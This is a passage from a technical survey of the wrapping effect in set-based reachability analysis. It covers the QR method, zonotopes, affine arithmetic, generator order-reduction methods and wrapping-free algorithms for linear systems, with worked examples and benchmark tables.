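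The QR factorisation puts rotation into Q, where it causes no wrapping, and puts stretching and shear into R. Lohner recommends sorting the edges by length before factorising, so that the first new axis lies along the longest edge, where a poor fit would add the most error.

On Neumaier's matrix, the QR method removes nearly all the artificial growth. The first diagonal entry of R, which governs growth along the main axis, is 8.84 at the first step, 2.42 at the second and 2.09 at the third, and it tends to the true factor of 2. If the initial widths are again 10⁻¹⁵ and we ignore new errors, the ranges after 35 steps are almost exactly the true ones.

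Nedialkov and colleagues compared the methods on a stable system with two variables, adding a small new error at each step. The parallelepiped method's enclosures were reasonable for the first few steps but much too large by the ninth, when the QR method's were much tighter. They also studied blunting, a compromise by Berz and Makino that keeps the moving edges but pushes them apart before they become parallel. On larger test problems, blunting sometimes controlled errors better than the QR method and sometimes worse, depending on how far it pushed the edges.

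Lohner tested the QR method on the nonlinear system from which Neumaier's matrix comes, and Neumaier reports the results. Every path of this system stays bounded, but most pass repeatedly through an unstable region. Lohner's program AWA kept its error below 0.01 for about 20 periods from one starting point, but for only about one period from another that was closer to the unstable equilibrium. In both cases the program broke down soon afterwards. On a stable linear system, by contrast, the enclosure was accurate to about 14 digits at time 10 and had not changed by time 1,000.

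### Wrapping as numerical instability

*Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* (Nedialkov and Jackson, 2001) treats wrapping as a form of numerical instability, in which a method amplifies errors from earlier steps more than the underlying system does. Researchers had mostly treated it as a geometric problem of finding shapes that fit the solution set closely. The instability view lets an analyst judge a method without geometry, by the eigenvalues of the matrix that carries its error bounds forward.

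Each step multiplies the error bounds by |A| for plain boxes and by |R| for the QR method. Because R is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Removing minus signs from R doesn't change their absolute values, so ρ(|R|) = ρ(R), whereas ρ(|A|) can be far larger than ρ(A). Repeatedly factoring A·Q is also a standard algorithm for finding the eigenvalues of A. If these all have different absolute values and none is zero, the diagonal entries of |R| tend to those absolute values, and ρ(|R|) tends to ρ(A). In the long run, the error bounds then grow at the same rate as the system.

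Revol quotes the resulting bound for a matrix with a full set of eigenvectors:

width(k) ≤ cond(P)·ρ(A)ᵏ·width(0) + a term for the disturbances

P is the matrix of eigenvectors. Its condition number, cond(P), equals 1 when they are perpendicular and becomes large when some of them are nearly parallel. For Neumaier's matrix it is 17, which gives a bound of 17 × 2ᵏ. Neumaier derives the same expression as a limit on the true deviations. Nearly parallel eigenvectors increase the bound by a constant factor that does not compound with each step.

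The guarantee is weaker for systems that oscillate. When the largest eigenvalues are a complex pair, Nedialkov and Jackson show only that ρ(|R|) is at least ρ(A) and that ρ(R) fluctuates from step to step. In their examples, the errors were still not much larger than those of an ordinary numerical method. Their analysis also assumes that A is the same at every step. Kühn found a simple example on which the QR method's over-approximation error grows exponentially, and responded by replacing parallelepipeds with zonotopes, which can have many more edges.

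### Tests in 10 and 100 dimensions

Revol compared seven methods on matrices of dimension 10 and 100. All the matrices had ρ(A) < 1 < ρ(|A|), so the true sets stayed bounded and plain boxes were certain to diverge. Some matrices were well-conditioned and others ill-conditioned, and in some the entries differed by up to ten orders of magnitude. Three of the methods used one fixed set of perpendicular axes throughout. Another, affine arithmetic, records how each variable depends on a growing list of separate error sources.

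| Method | Outcome, n = 10 | Seconds, n = 10 | Outcome, n = 100 | Seconds, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | diverged | 0.008–0.009 | diverged | 0.014–0.016 |
| Fixed perpendicular axes (three versions) | diverged | 0.015–0.033 | diverged | 0.036–0.158 |
| Lohner's QR method | diverged | 0.016–0.018 | diverged | 0.061–0.080 |
| Every k-th step | converged | 0.002–0.005 | converged | 0.005–0.007 |
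| Affine arithmetic | converged | 8.2–8.8 | diverged later | 71–77 |

In 10 dimensions the divergence was clear after 30 or 40 steps, and in 100 dimensions after 40 or 50. Computing every k-th step was the fastest method and the only one that converged throughout. Affine arithmetic took hundreds of times as long as any other method. In 100 dimensions it only delayed the divergence, because its small leftover error terms still grew exponentially.

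The failure of the QR method is surprising because ρ(A) was below 1 in every test, and the bound above then shrinks, apart from the disturbance term. Complex eigenvalues may be part of the reason, as random matrices often have them. Revol's printed algorithm also differs from Lohner's in that it factors R·Q at each step instead of A·Q and uses only the latest factor as the new axes. When the eigenvalues have different absolute values, that factor tends towards the original axes, so the method would return to plain boxes. If the program followed the printed algorithm, these runs are weak evidence about the standard QR method.

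The experiments use exactly known matrices. Revol also ran preliminary tests in which each matrix entry was an interval whose width was about a thousandth of its central value. In fewer than five steps, the computed widths were several million times those for the exact matrix. Nonlinear systems produce interval matrices like these because their slopes vary across the tracked set.

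## Zonotopes and the error from simplifying them

The parallelepiped and QR methods allow only n edge directions, so fitting in new errors enlarges the set. A zonotope can have any number of edge directions, so it can take in new errors without being distorted. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_h, called generators:

Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h·g_h : every βᵢ lies in [−1, 1]}

Sweeping a zonotope's centre back and forth along g₁ makes a line segment, and sweeping that segment along g₂ makes a parallelogram. In the plane, sweeping the parallelogram along a third direction makes a hexagon. A box is a zonotope whose n generators are parallel to the axes. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by the dimension, h/n, so a box has order 1.

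### Why each step is exact

Multiplying any point of Z by a matrix A gives

A·(c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h·g_h) = A·c + β₁·(A·g₁) + … + β_h·(A·g_h)

Applying a linear map A to Z leaves the coefficients βᵢ unchanged, so A·Z is a zonotope with centre A·c and generators A·gᵢ. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is also a zonotope, with the sum of their centres as its centre and both lists of generators combined. Computing the reachable sets of a linear system with an added disturbance takes only these two operations, so if the starting set and the disturbance set are zonotopes, every reachable set is one too, and the calculation is exact apart from rounding.

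Rotating the square therefore adds no error when it is stored as a zonotope. A 45-degree turn changes its generators from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). After eight turns the square is back where it started, whereas repeated boxing would make it 16 times as wide.

For the car in the first section, the starting set has centre (0.5, 1.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). One step moves the centre to (2, 1.5) and the generators to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the disturbance adds a third generator, (0, 0.1). The volume of a zonotope is 2ⁿ times the sum of |det| over every choice of n generators (a formula used in *Zonotents*, Kousik 2026). Here it gives 4 × (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 1.4, the exact area of the hexagon. The range of each variable is easier to compute, because its half-width is the sum of the absolute values of that variable's entries in the generators.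 For the speed this is 0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the speed lies between 0.9 and 2.1.

Other shapes lack this combination of exactness and efficiency. *Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) compares them. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so it must be enclosed in another ellipsoid. General polytopes (shapes with flat faces) can represent the sum exactly, but working with them becomes very computationally demanding above about five dimensions. However, zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, and the overlap of two zonotopes is often not a zonotope. This is a problem when a system changes its behaviour at a boundary, because the analyst must cut the set there.

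### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic applies the same idea to the quantities in a formula. It writes each quantity as

x = c + γ₁ε₁ + γ₂ε₂ + … + γ_k·ε_k

where each noise symbol εᵢ stands for one source of uncertainty and lies in [−1, 1]. Two quantities that depend on the same source share its symbol. Taken together, the possible values of several such quantities form a zonotope with one generator for each symbol.

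Shared symbols remove the over-approximation that intervals produced for the car. Its starting position is p = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and its speed is v = 1.5 + 0.5ε₂, so without a disturbance its new position is 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. Subtracting the speed cancels ε₂ and leaves 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, whose range is exactly the starting range [0, 1], whereas interval arithmetic gave [−1, 2].

Affine arithmetic keeps only linear dependencies. Multiplying two quantities produces products of noise symbols, and the method replaces these with one new term large enough to cover them. For x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.6], the factors are 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and 0.5 − 0.1ε₁. The linear terms cancel and the product is 0.25 − 0.01ε₁², which becomes 0.25 + 0.01ε₂. The result, [0.24, 0.26], is twice as wide as the true range, while plain interval evaluation gives a range 20 times as wide. The affine result is still too wide because ε₂ can be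 positive, while −ε₁² cannot. Polynomial zonotopes, covered in a later section, keep higher powers such as ε₁².

This loss can make affine arithmetic worse than intervals. In *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of squaring a quantity between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [1, 9], but affine arithmetic gives [−1, 9], which contains zero, so dividing by the square fails. They fix this by computing an ordinary interval alongside each affine quantity and using the intersection of the two ranges.

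Affine arithmetic can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when small uncertainties recur many times. Rump and Kashiwagi evaluated the expanded form of (x − 3)⁸, which has nine terms, for x within 0.0001 of 4. Interval arithmetic gave about [−658, 660], and affine arithmetic gave [0.978, 1.026]. They also solved a system of 20 linear equations by simple elimination. The affine bounds were typically two million times narrower than the interval bounds, but took about 20 times as long to compute.

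In their test on the Hénon map, a nonlinear rule with two variables, ordinary intervals became infinite after 46 steps. The affine bounds widened slightly and then shrank over 500 steps when each new rounding error had its own symbol, but they became infinite after 74 steps when the program pooled the rounding errors into one unshared error bound per variable.

### Too many generators

If the starting set has n generators and each step adds n more, there are n(N + 1) generators after N steps. With 10 variables and 1,000 steps, that is 10,010 generators, which a modern computer handles easily. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 steps, it is about ten million, which take up 80 gigabytes. Each step must also multiply every generator by A, so the total work grows with N², to about 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications in the second example. In 1998 Kühn judged the unreduced calculation acceptable only for a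 small number of steps.

Some operations become impractical much sooner. The volume formula, for example, has one determinant for every choice of n generators, or about 3 × 10²³ for 10 variables after 100 steps.

Analysts therefore use order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The added points bring back the wrapping effect.

The zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) is a hexagon. Its three pairs of generators have determinants of absolute value 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its area is 4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 8. The enclosing box runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in each direction and has area 9, because it includes two corners that lie outside the hexagon.

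Before any rotation, the box gives the exact range of both variables. After both sets are rotated by 45 degrees, the first variable ranges over ±1.41 in the true set but ±2.12 in the box, which is 50 percent too wide. The error was already present in the two corners, and the rotation moved them to where they affect the bounds.

### Boxing and absorption

Most common reduction methods can be written in one form, as Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff explain in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*. The analyst chooses an invertible matrix T, whose columns are the edge directions of the new shape, and computes

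reduced set = T·box(T⁻¹·Z)

This expresses Z in the new directions, encloses it in a box, and converts the box back to the original coordinates. To end up with more than n generators, the analyst applies the formula to only some of Z's generators and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, reducing to order ρ by boxing keeps (ρ − 1)n generators and replaces the others with n new ones.

Antoine Girard's method boxes along the original axes, so T is the identity matrix. The new generators are the columns of a diagonal matrix whose entries are the sums of |g| over the removed generators. To choose which generators to remove, the method gives each one the score

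‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and ‖g‖∞ is the largest of them. A generator parallel to an axis scores zero, because boxing it adds nothing. Christophe Combastel's method boxes in the same way but removes the shortest generators.

The PCA method aligns its box with the principal axes of the generators, the perpendicular directions in which they are most spread out. It puts the generators into the columns of a matrix G, finds the eigenvectors of G·Gᵀ and uses them as the columns of T. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, T⁻¹ equals Tᵀ, which makes the method fast and numerically stable.

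Joseph Scott's method absorbs surplus generators into existing ones. It selects n independent generators as a basis G\*, writes each surplus generator g as G\*·v, and lengthens the basis generators to cover the surplus:

new G\* = G\*·(I + diag(sum of |v|))

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over all surplus generators. This works well when the basis generators are nearly perpendicular, but when they are nearly parallel, even a small surplus generator can have very large coefficients v, as happens in the parallelepiped method.

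For the hexagon above, these choices give the following areas when the method reduces it to order 1:

| Method | Area | Area if the hexagon is first turned 45° |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 8 | 8 |
| Girard or Combastel | 9 | 12 |
| PCA | 12 | 12 |
| Absorb (0.5, 0.5) into the other two | 9 | 9 |
| Absorb (0, 1) into the other two | 12 | 12 |

Boxing along the original axes depends on how the set happens to be turned. Absorption does not, but it depends on the basis.

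Kousik instead proposes attaching a probability density to the zonotope and discarding parts that carry little probability, so the set need not grow at each reduction. However, the proof then only bounds the probability that the state leaves the computed sets, rather than covering every allowed disturbance.

### Keeping old errors intact

Kühn found a way to reduce zonotopes repeatedly without exponential over-approximation error. His method, the cascade reduction, stores m blocks of n generators, so the zonotope has order m. It often encloses small, recent errors in boxes, but rarely does so for large, old ones.

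With two blocks, each step works as follows:

1. Multiply both blocks by the matrix for that step.
2. Box the new error together with the recent block.
3. If the result is larger than the old block, box everything together into the old block and empty the recent one.

If the matrix is the identity and each step adds an error of size 1, the method boxes the old block at steps 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, only eight times in 1,000 steps. Always reducing the smaller block instead makes the error grow exponentially again, because the two blocks alternate as the smaller one and each is boxed every second step on average.

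Kühn's theorem has two conditions. The new error at each step must be no larger than some δ, and there must be a fixed limit on how much the matrices for any run of consecutive steps can stretch a vector. For m of at least 2, the Hausdorff distance between the reduced and unreduced sets after N steps is then at most

δ·c₁·exp(c₂·N^(1/m))

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on N. With m = 3, a horizon a thousand times longer makes the exponent only ten times larger. Memory and time per step are both proportional to m, and Kühn gives 3 to 15 as typical values.

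Kühn concludes that a high enough order makes the wrapping effect as small as desired. The theorem covers only the error from reduction, not the error from linearizing a nonlinear system. Its second condition excludes systems whose true growth is unbounded, and Kühn did not establish whether the bound still holds under rounding. The next section describes a way to keep the reduction error out of the recursion for linear systems.

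In one test, Kühn used a repeating sequence of six stretches and shears that returns every point to its starting position. The QR method doubles the set in each cycle, so after 1,000 steps the set is about 10⁵⁰ times too large. With the m = 10 cascade, no excess was visible on a graph. On an area-preserving version of the Hénon map, the cascade with m = 15 ran for more than 33,000 steps. On the Lorenz system, a three-variable model known for chaos, adding blocks beyond a certain number did not help. The sets still grew because the orbit Kühn followed is unstable.

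### Comparing the methods

Kopetzki and colleagues tested reduction methods on 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order, reducing each to order 1. They divided the volume of each reduced zonotope by the volume of the original and took the n-th root, which gives an average excess per dimension. In this table, "basis search" tries every set of n generators as the matrix T, and "optimisation" searches directly for the enclosing shape with the smallest volume.

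| Dimension | Starting order | Box | PCA | Basis search | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.11 | 1.71 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.39 |

The n-th root makes these figures look small. An excess of 2.11 per dimension in six dimensions means the box has about 88 times the true volume. The running time of the better methods also grows quickly. For six dimensions and order 6, the basis search took over nine minutes per zonotope and the optimisation about 3.4 seconds, while PCA took about a millisecond.

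From 20 dimensions up, only boxing and PCA ran in a reasonable time. In 60 dimensions, starting from order 10, PCA was 8 percent tighter than boxing per dimension, so its enclosure had less than 1 percent of the box's volume.

Reducing to an order above 1 is harder to optimise because the computer must check that the new zonotope contains the old one. In *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) note that this kind of check is NP-complete for a broad class of shapes that includes zonotopes. They replace it with a linear program that may reject a valid enclosure but never accepts an invalid one, and this lost little accuracy in their zonotope examples.

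Tests that reduce random zonotopes once are of limited use for predicting error in reachability analysis, where each reduction affects the next and the system determines the shapes. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared seven methods on sets from a pendulum model and found that the volume error depended mainly on the geometry of the sets rather than the method.

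Switching between reduction methods during a run can matter far more than choosing the best single one. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* on a monitor that raises an alarm if a simulated robot arm might have entered a forbidden region. They judged false alarms against an unreduced zonotope. The monitor has the same problem of accumulating generators as pure reachability analysis, but it also takes in new measurements.

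| Reduction | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Combastel only | 29.68% |
| Girard only | 32.60% |
| Scott only | 39.70% |
| PCA only | 62.11% |
| Switching between the four | 1.76–5.08% |

The switching controllers that planned ahead used Scott's method about 85 percent of the time, although it performed poorly on its own. This is probably because absorption gradually skews the basis, and an occasional boxing step makes it perpendicular again. Planning several steps ahead added little, because choosing the best method for just the current step already cut the false-positive rate to 1.96 percent.

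### RAZeR

In November 2026, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) introduced a method that makes this choice separately for each generator, in *RAZeR*. It treats reduction as preparation for the next step. If M is the matrix for that step, the wrapping cost of boxing a generator g is

W(M, g) = ‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖M·g‖₁

The first term is the generator's contribution to the next ranges if the method boxes it now, and the second is its contribution if the method leaves it alone. In the hexagon example, M is a 45-degree turn. Boxing (1, 0) adds nothing, but boxing (0.5, 0.5) adds 1.41 − 0.71 = 0.71, the same excess half-width that appeared after the turn.

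The predicted error from absorbing g = G\*·v has the same form, with |M·G\*|·|v| in place of |M|·|g|. RAZeR absorbs a generator when this error is smaller than the predicted error from boxing it, then boxes as many of the remaining generators as needed to reach the required order. A poor prediction of M can loosen the result but not make it unsound, because both operations always enclose the original set.

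The evaluation covered eleven nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, for a total of 44 runs per method. RAZeR took about 10 percent longer on average than the methods it was compared with, and it matched or beat the best of them in 82 percent of cases. This table gives the final size of the computed set for three scenarios: LALO-W05, a biochemical model; ROES, the chaotic Rössler system; and JET, a jet engine model. "Failed" means the set grew so fast that the analysis broke down.

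| Scenario | Order | Girard | Combastel | PCA | Scott | RAZeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALO-W05 | 3 | 1.69 | failed | failed | failed | 1.35 |
| LALO-W05 | 20 | 0.0605 | 0.124 | failed | failed | 0.0418 |
| ROES | 3 | 24.8 | failed | failed | failed | 8.63 |
| ROES | 20 | 3.59 | 8.97 | failed | failed | 3.56 |
| JET | 3 | failed | failed | 0.105 | 0.0276 | 0.159 |
| JET | 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0738 | 0.0252 | 0.0269 | 0.0319 |
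| Runs completed | all | 43 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 18 of 44 | 9 of 44 | 44 of 44 |

RAZeR did worse on JET and on ROBE, a model of a chemical reaction. On ROBE at order 3, its final set was more than seven times as large as Combastel's, though at order 20 the two were almost equal. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute the poor results to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix. In their tests, a variant of RAZeR that ignores the next matrix and uses a fixed threshold did much better on both scenarios at order 3, which supports this explanation.

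Keeping more generators often helped more than changing the reduction method. On ROES, raising the order from 3 to 20 shrank Girard's final set by a factor of about seven, while the running time stayed at about 18 seconds. At order 20, RAZeR's set was less than 1 percent smaller than Girard's.

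## Linear systems, where the artificial growth can be removed

Order reduction enlarges a zonotope, and the next step multiplies the enlarged set by the system matrix A. If a linear system has the same A and disturbance set at every step, an analyst can rearrange the calculation so that A never multiplies a reduced set. Reduction errors then add up instead of compounding, and the wrapping effect disappears.

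### Corner lists and simplified loops

The reachable sets obey R(k+1) = A·R(k) ⊕ W. If R(0) and W are convex polytopes, an exact method can list the corners of each set and move them forward. Each Minkowski sum adds corners, so the lists soon become too long. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) shows that the set after k − 1 steps can have more than (2k)ⁿ⁻¹/√n corners. For k = 100, that is about 140 corners in two dimensions and more than 10²⁰ in ten. The work for N steps grows roughly as Nⁿ⁻¹.

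The usual remedy is to simplify inside the loop:

C(k+1) = simplify(A·C(k) ⊕ W)

The amount of computation is now proportional to the number of steps, but the error can grow exponentially. Most earlier research looked for better ways to simplify the sets. Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya, for example, chose enclosures that touch the true set in one direction and updated that direction at each step to maintain contact. Le Guernic and colleagues point out that none of these algorithms came with a bound on the overall error. In some systems, the contact directions all converge to the same one, which leaves the enclosure loose in other directions.

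### Simplifying only the running sum

Writing out three steps of the recursion gives

R(3) = A³·R(0) ⊕ A²·W ⊕ A·W ⊕ W

The next set, R(4), contains the same three disturbance terms and one new one, A³·W. The old terms therefore need no further multiplication. The 2006 algorithm keeps three sets:

- X(k) = Aᵏ·R(0), the effect of the starting states
- V(k) = Aᵏ·W, the newest disturbance term
- S(k) = W ⊕ A·W ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹·W, the running sum, which starts as the single point 0

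Each step works as follows:

1. Enclose V(k) in a box and add it to the running sum, so that S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ box(V(k)).
2. Multiply the original, unboxed X(k) and V(k) by A.
3. Output box(X(k+1)) ⊕ S(k+1) as the enclosure of R(k+1).

The number of generators in X and in V stays constant, so neither set ever needs reduction. S needs simplifying, but it is never multiplied afterwards. Neumaier's lower bound on error growth concerns methods that carry the stored error box forward, so it does not apply here.

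With boxes, the output is also the smallest box around the true reachable set, so the range of every variable is exact at every step, apart from rounding. This holds because the largest value of a variable over a Minkowski sum is the sum of its largest values over the two parts, which gives box(P) ⊕ box(Q) = box(P ⊕ Q) for any sets P and Q. The box can still contain unreachable corners, as the car's box did, but they no longer affect later steps.

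Suppose the rotating square turns 45 degrees per step and a disturbance moves each coordinate by up to 0.1. Each coordinate then ranges over plus or minus the following amounts:

| Steps | Boxing inside the loop | Boxing only the running sum (exact range) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.6 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 318 | 2.93 |
| 80 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 10.7 |

The growth in the last column is real, because a disturbance that always pushes in the worst direction can drive the state that far.

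The rearrangement also saves work. In the earlier example with 1,000 variables and 10,000 steps, moving only X and V cuts the number of multiplications from about 5 × 10¹⁶ to about 2 × 10¹³. In the 2006 tests, 100 steps in 200 dimensions took 131 seconds with boxes and 136 seconds with every generator kept, but boxes cut memory use from 133 to 3.7 megabytes.

### Bounding only the directions that matter

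A safety limit often concerns one quantity, such as a temperature, and checking it does not require the whole set. The support function of a set Ω gives the farthest that the set extends in a direction ℓ:

ρ(Ω, ℓ) = the largest value of ℓ·x over all x in Ω

The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two support functions. For a linear map, ρ(A·Ω, ℓ) = ρ(Ω, Aᵀℓ), so the analyst can transform the direction instead of the set. Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, combine these rules into

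ρ(R(k), ℓ) = ρ(R(0), (Aᵀ)ᵏℓ) + ρ(W, ℓ) + ρ(W, Aᵀℓ) + … + ρ(W, (Aᵀ)ᵏ⁻¹ℓ)

At each step, the algorithm multiplies a single stored vector by Aᵀ and updates one running total. For simple starting and disturbance sets, the work per direction is proportional to N·n². The bound is exact in the chosen direction for any starting and disturbance sets that are closed, bounded and convex.

For the car, the direction (−1, 1) measures speed minus position. Multiplying it by Aᵀ gives (−1, 0), which measures the negative of the starting position, a value that is at most 0. The disturbance adds at most 0.1, so after one step the speed exceeds the position by at most 0.1. This single bound removes the impossible corner of the box at position 1 and speed 2.1.

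On random systems with 500 variables, Girard and Le Guernic bounded the reachable set in one direction over 100 steps in 0.28 seconds, while the 2006 algorithm took 86 seconds. The advantage depends on needing few directions. With 200 variables and 200 directions, the two methods took 11.1 and 11.4 seconds.

Describing the whole set still takes a lot of computation. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that approximating an n-dimensional convex set to a relative accuracy ε can take on the order of 1/εⁿ⁻¹ directions. Support functions avoid this exponential growth only when the safety question involves few directions.

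### What the rearrangement requires

The running sum works because each old term stays the same from one step to the next. If the matrix changes over time, this fails. After two steps the set is

R(2) = A(1)·A(0)·R(0) ⊕ A(1)·W ⊕ W

and the third step puts A(2) in front of every term, including the old ones. If all the matrices are known in advance, the analyst can recompute every term at each step. This avoids wrapping, but the work grows with N² instead of N. Simplifying the sum to save that work brings wrapping back. A disturbance set that changes its size or shape over time causes the same problem. For this case, Bogomolov and colleagues return to the ordinary recursion, so their method is free of wrapping only when the disturbance set is constant.

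Uncertain matrices are harder still. Suppose a system rotates by a fixed but unknown angle between 44 and 46 degrees. The sine and cosine of that angle both lie between about 0.695 and 0.719. A method that stores them as separate intervals must allow both to be 0.719 at once, which is impossible for a rotation. The resulting matrix lengthens every vector by 1.7 percent per step, or by a factor of 5.6 over 100 steps and 28 million over 1,000, although every true rotation preserves length. This is the dependency problem applied to the entries of the matrix. Wrapping adds further error, because an uncertain matrix generally does not turn a zonotope into another zonotope, so the method must enclose the result at each step. Revol's tests with interval matrices show how severe the combination can be.

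The sets must also be convex, or the analyst must first replace them with their convex hulls. Linear maps and Minkowski sums keep convex sets convex, but nonlinear maps can make them nonconvex.

For a continuous system dx/dt = M·x + w with a constant matrix M, the step matrix is A = e^(Mδ), where δ is the time step. The analyst must also enlarge the starting and disturbance sets slightly to cover the moments between steps. Smaller steps need less enlargement, but the proof then takes more steps.

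### Ten thousand variables in pairs

Bogomolov and colleagues handle high-dimensional systems by dividing the variables into pairs. They compute the powers of A in full but store the reachable set as one two-dimensional set per pair. A pair's set at step k combines the starting sets of all the pairs, each transformed by the matching 2 × 2 block of Aᵏ. The program skips blocks that are zero and pairs that do not affect the safety property. Approximating a two-dimensional set to within ε takes only about 1/√ε directions.

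However, the method discards the relationships between different pairs of variables, which introduces error. For a stable system with a constant disturbance set, Bogomolov and colleagues prove a bound on this error that holds at every step, however long the horizon. The bound is proportional to the number of pairs times the sum of their widths. If the variables have similar widths and the system's other constants stay fixed, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

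The largest test was a circuit model with 10,913 variables. The program took 392 seconds to prove bounds on two of the variables over a horizon of 20 time units, including all the moments between steps. When it had to bound every variable, using 20,000 smaller steps, it had not finished after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

They measured accuracy on six smaller models, with 8 to 384 variables, against SpaceEx, an established tool that uses support functions. For the variable they checked, the final bounds were 30 percent tighter than SpaceEx's in one model, at most 22 percent looser in four, and 82 percent looser in the sixth. The method failed to prove the required limits for a space station model with 270 variables and another model with 1,006. Both limits concern quantities that combine many variables, so the lost relationships between pairs matter most there.

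### A billion variables and one unknown

*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) analyses heat spreading through a block divided into 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, with one temperature variable per cell. The horizon was 20 time units in 1,000 steps. The paper gives the running time as 13 hours 26 minutes in one place and about 30 hours in another.

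Three features of the problem made this possible:

- The only uncertainty was the initial temperature of one heated region, between 0.9 and 1.1. Everything else started at 0.
- The safety question concerned only the temperature at the centre.
- Each cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so each row of the matrix has about seven non-zero entries out of a billion.

With one unknown number, the reachable set at any moment is a line segment in a billion-dimensional space. Scaling a single simulation by 0.9 and 1.1 gives both ends. The result shows that reachability analysis can handle an enormous linear model when its uncertainty is small, but not that it can compute a general billion-dimensional set.

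The simulation was still difficult because the full matrix e^(Mδ) would take up about 8 terabytes even for a million variables. Bak and colleagues instead used a Krylov method, which approximates the product of this matrix and a vector v using v, M·v, M²·v and so on. The standard error bound, which is computed in advance, was useless at about 10^16,000,000 for the million-cell version. A bound computed from intermediate results fell below the target of 10⁻⁶ after 544 terms.

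Adding cells lowered the highest computed central temperature from 0.0297 with 1,000 cells to 0.0101 with a million and 0.0088 with a billion.

Another test had far more uncertainty, with eight uncertain starting values for each of 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model (76 million variables in total). The safety question concerned a single average over all the copies, so the program could follow that one direction backwards, as support functions do. The program covered 300 steps in 79 minutes.

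These guarantees are weaker than those of the other methods because the program checks the system only at discrete time steps, not between them, allows no varying disturbance, and uses ordinary rounding. Bak and colleagues considered methods that guarantee bounds on rounding error infeasible at this scale.

### Choosing the accuracy automatically

Most tools require an expert to choose the time step and the number of generators, and they do not report how far the result is from the true set. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user set a maximum Hausdorff distance ε from the true set. The algorithm divides ε between the errors from time steps and from order reduction, then shortens the steps and keeps more generators until each error is within its share.

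This works only without wrapping. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, so the total error shrinks only if the error per step falls by more than half. It would not fall that fast if simplified sets were carried forward. For a two-variable circuit over a 2-second horizon, cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 raised the computing time only from 0.26 to 0.55 seconds.

A known error limit ε also resolves many false alarms. Shrinking the computed set by ε on all sides gives an inner set that contains only reachable states. If the inner set touches the unsafe region, the system is unsafe. If only the computed set touches it, the algorithm reduces ε and tries again. This test can't prove a system unsafe if some variables have no uncertainty, because the inner set is then empty.

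Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten problems with 48 to 1,000 variables from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. It proved all eight safe systems safe and both unsafe ones unsafe. The algorithm took 59 seconds on the 1,000-variable heat problem, while the expert-tuned tools CORA and JuliaReach took 9.3 and 32 seconds.

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, June 2026) drops the error limit and lets the safety property set the accuracy. Its algorithm prepares versions of the system for time steps of δ, 2δ, 4δ and so on, squaring the matrix each time, and starts with the longest step. If the computed set leaves the safe region, the algorithm goes back and halves the step. After four steps without a violation, it doubles the step again. A loose enclosure early on does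 little harm because the algorithm recomputes the effect of the starting states for each interval. Only the disturbance errors accumulate, and they do so additively.

Bjørn and colleagues compared the algorithm with fixed-step versions of the support-function and pair methods over a horizon of 20 time units. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Variables | Property-driven | Pairs | Support functions | Steps, property-driven | Steps, fixed |
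|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 200 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 28 | 20,000 |
| Space station | 270 | 0.33 | not proved | 2.9 | 1,042 | 33,334 |
| Beam | 384 | 4.4 | 343 | 778 | 12,501 | 400,000 |
| Circuit | 578 | 2.6 | 123 | 688 | 971 | 50,000 |

All the successful runs proved the same safety limits, but the property-driven enclosures can be much looser wherever the safe region allows it. A new safety limit therefore requires a new calculation.

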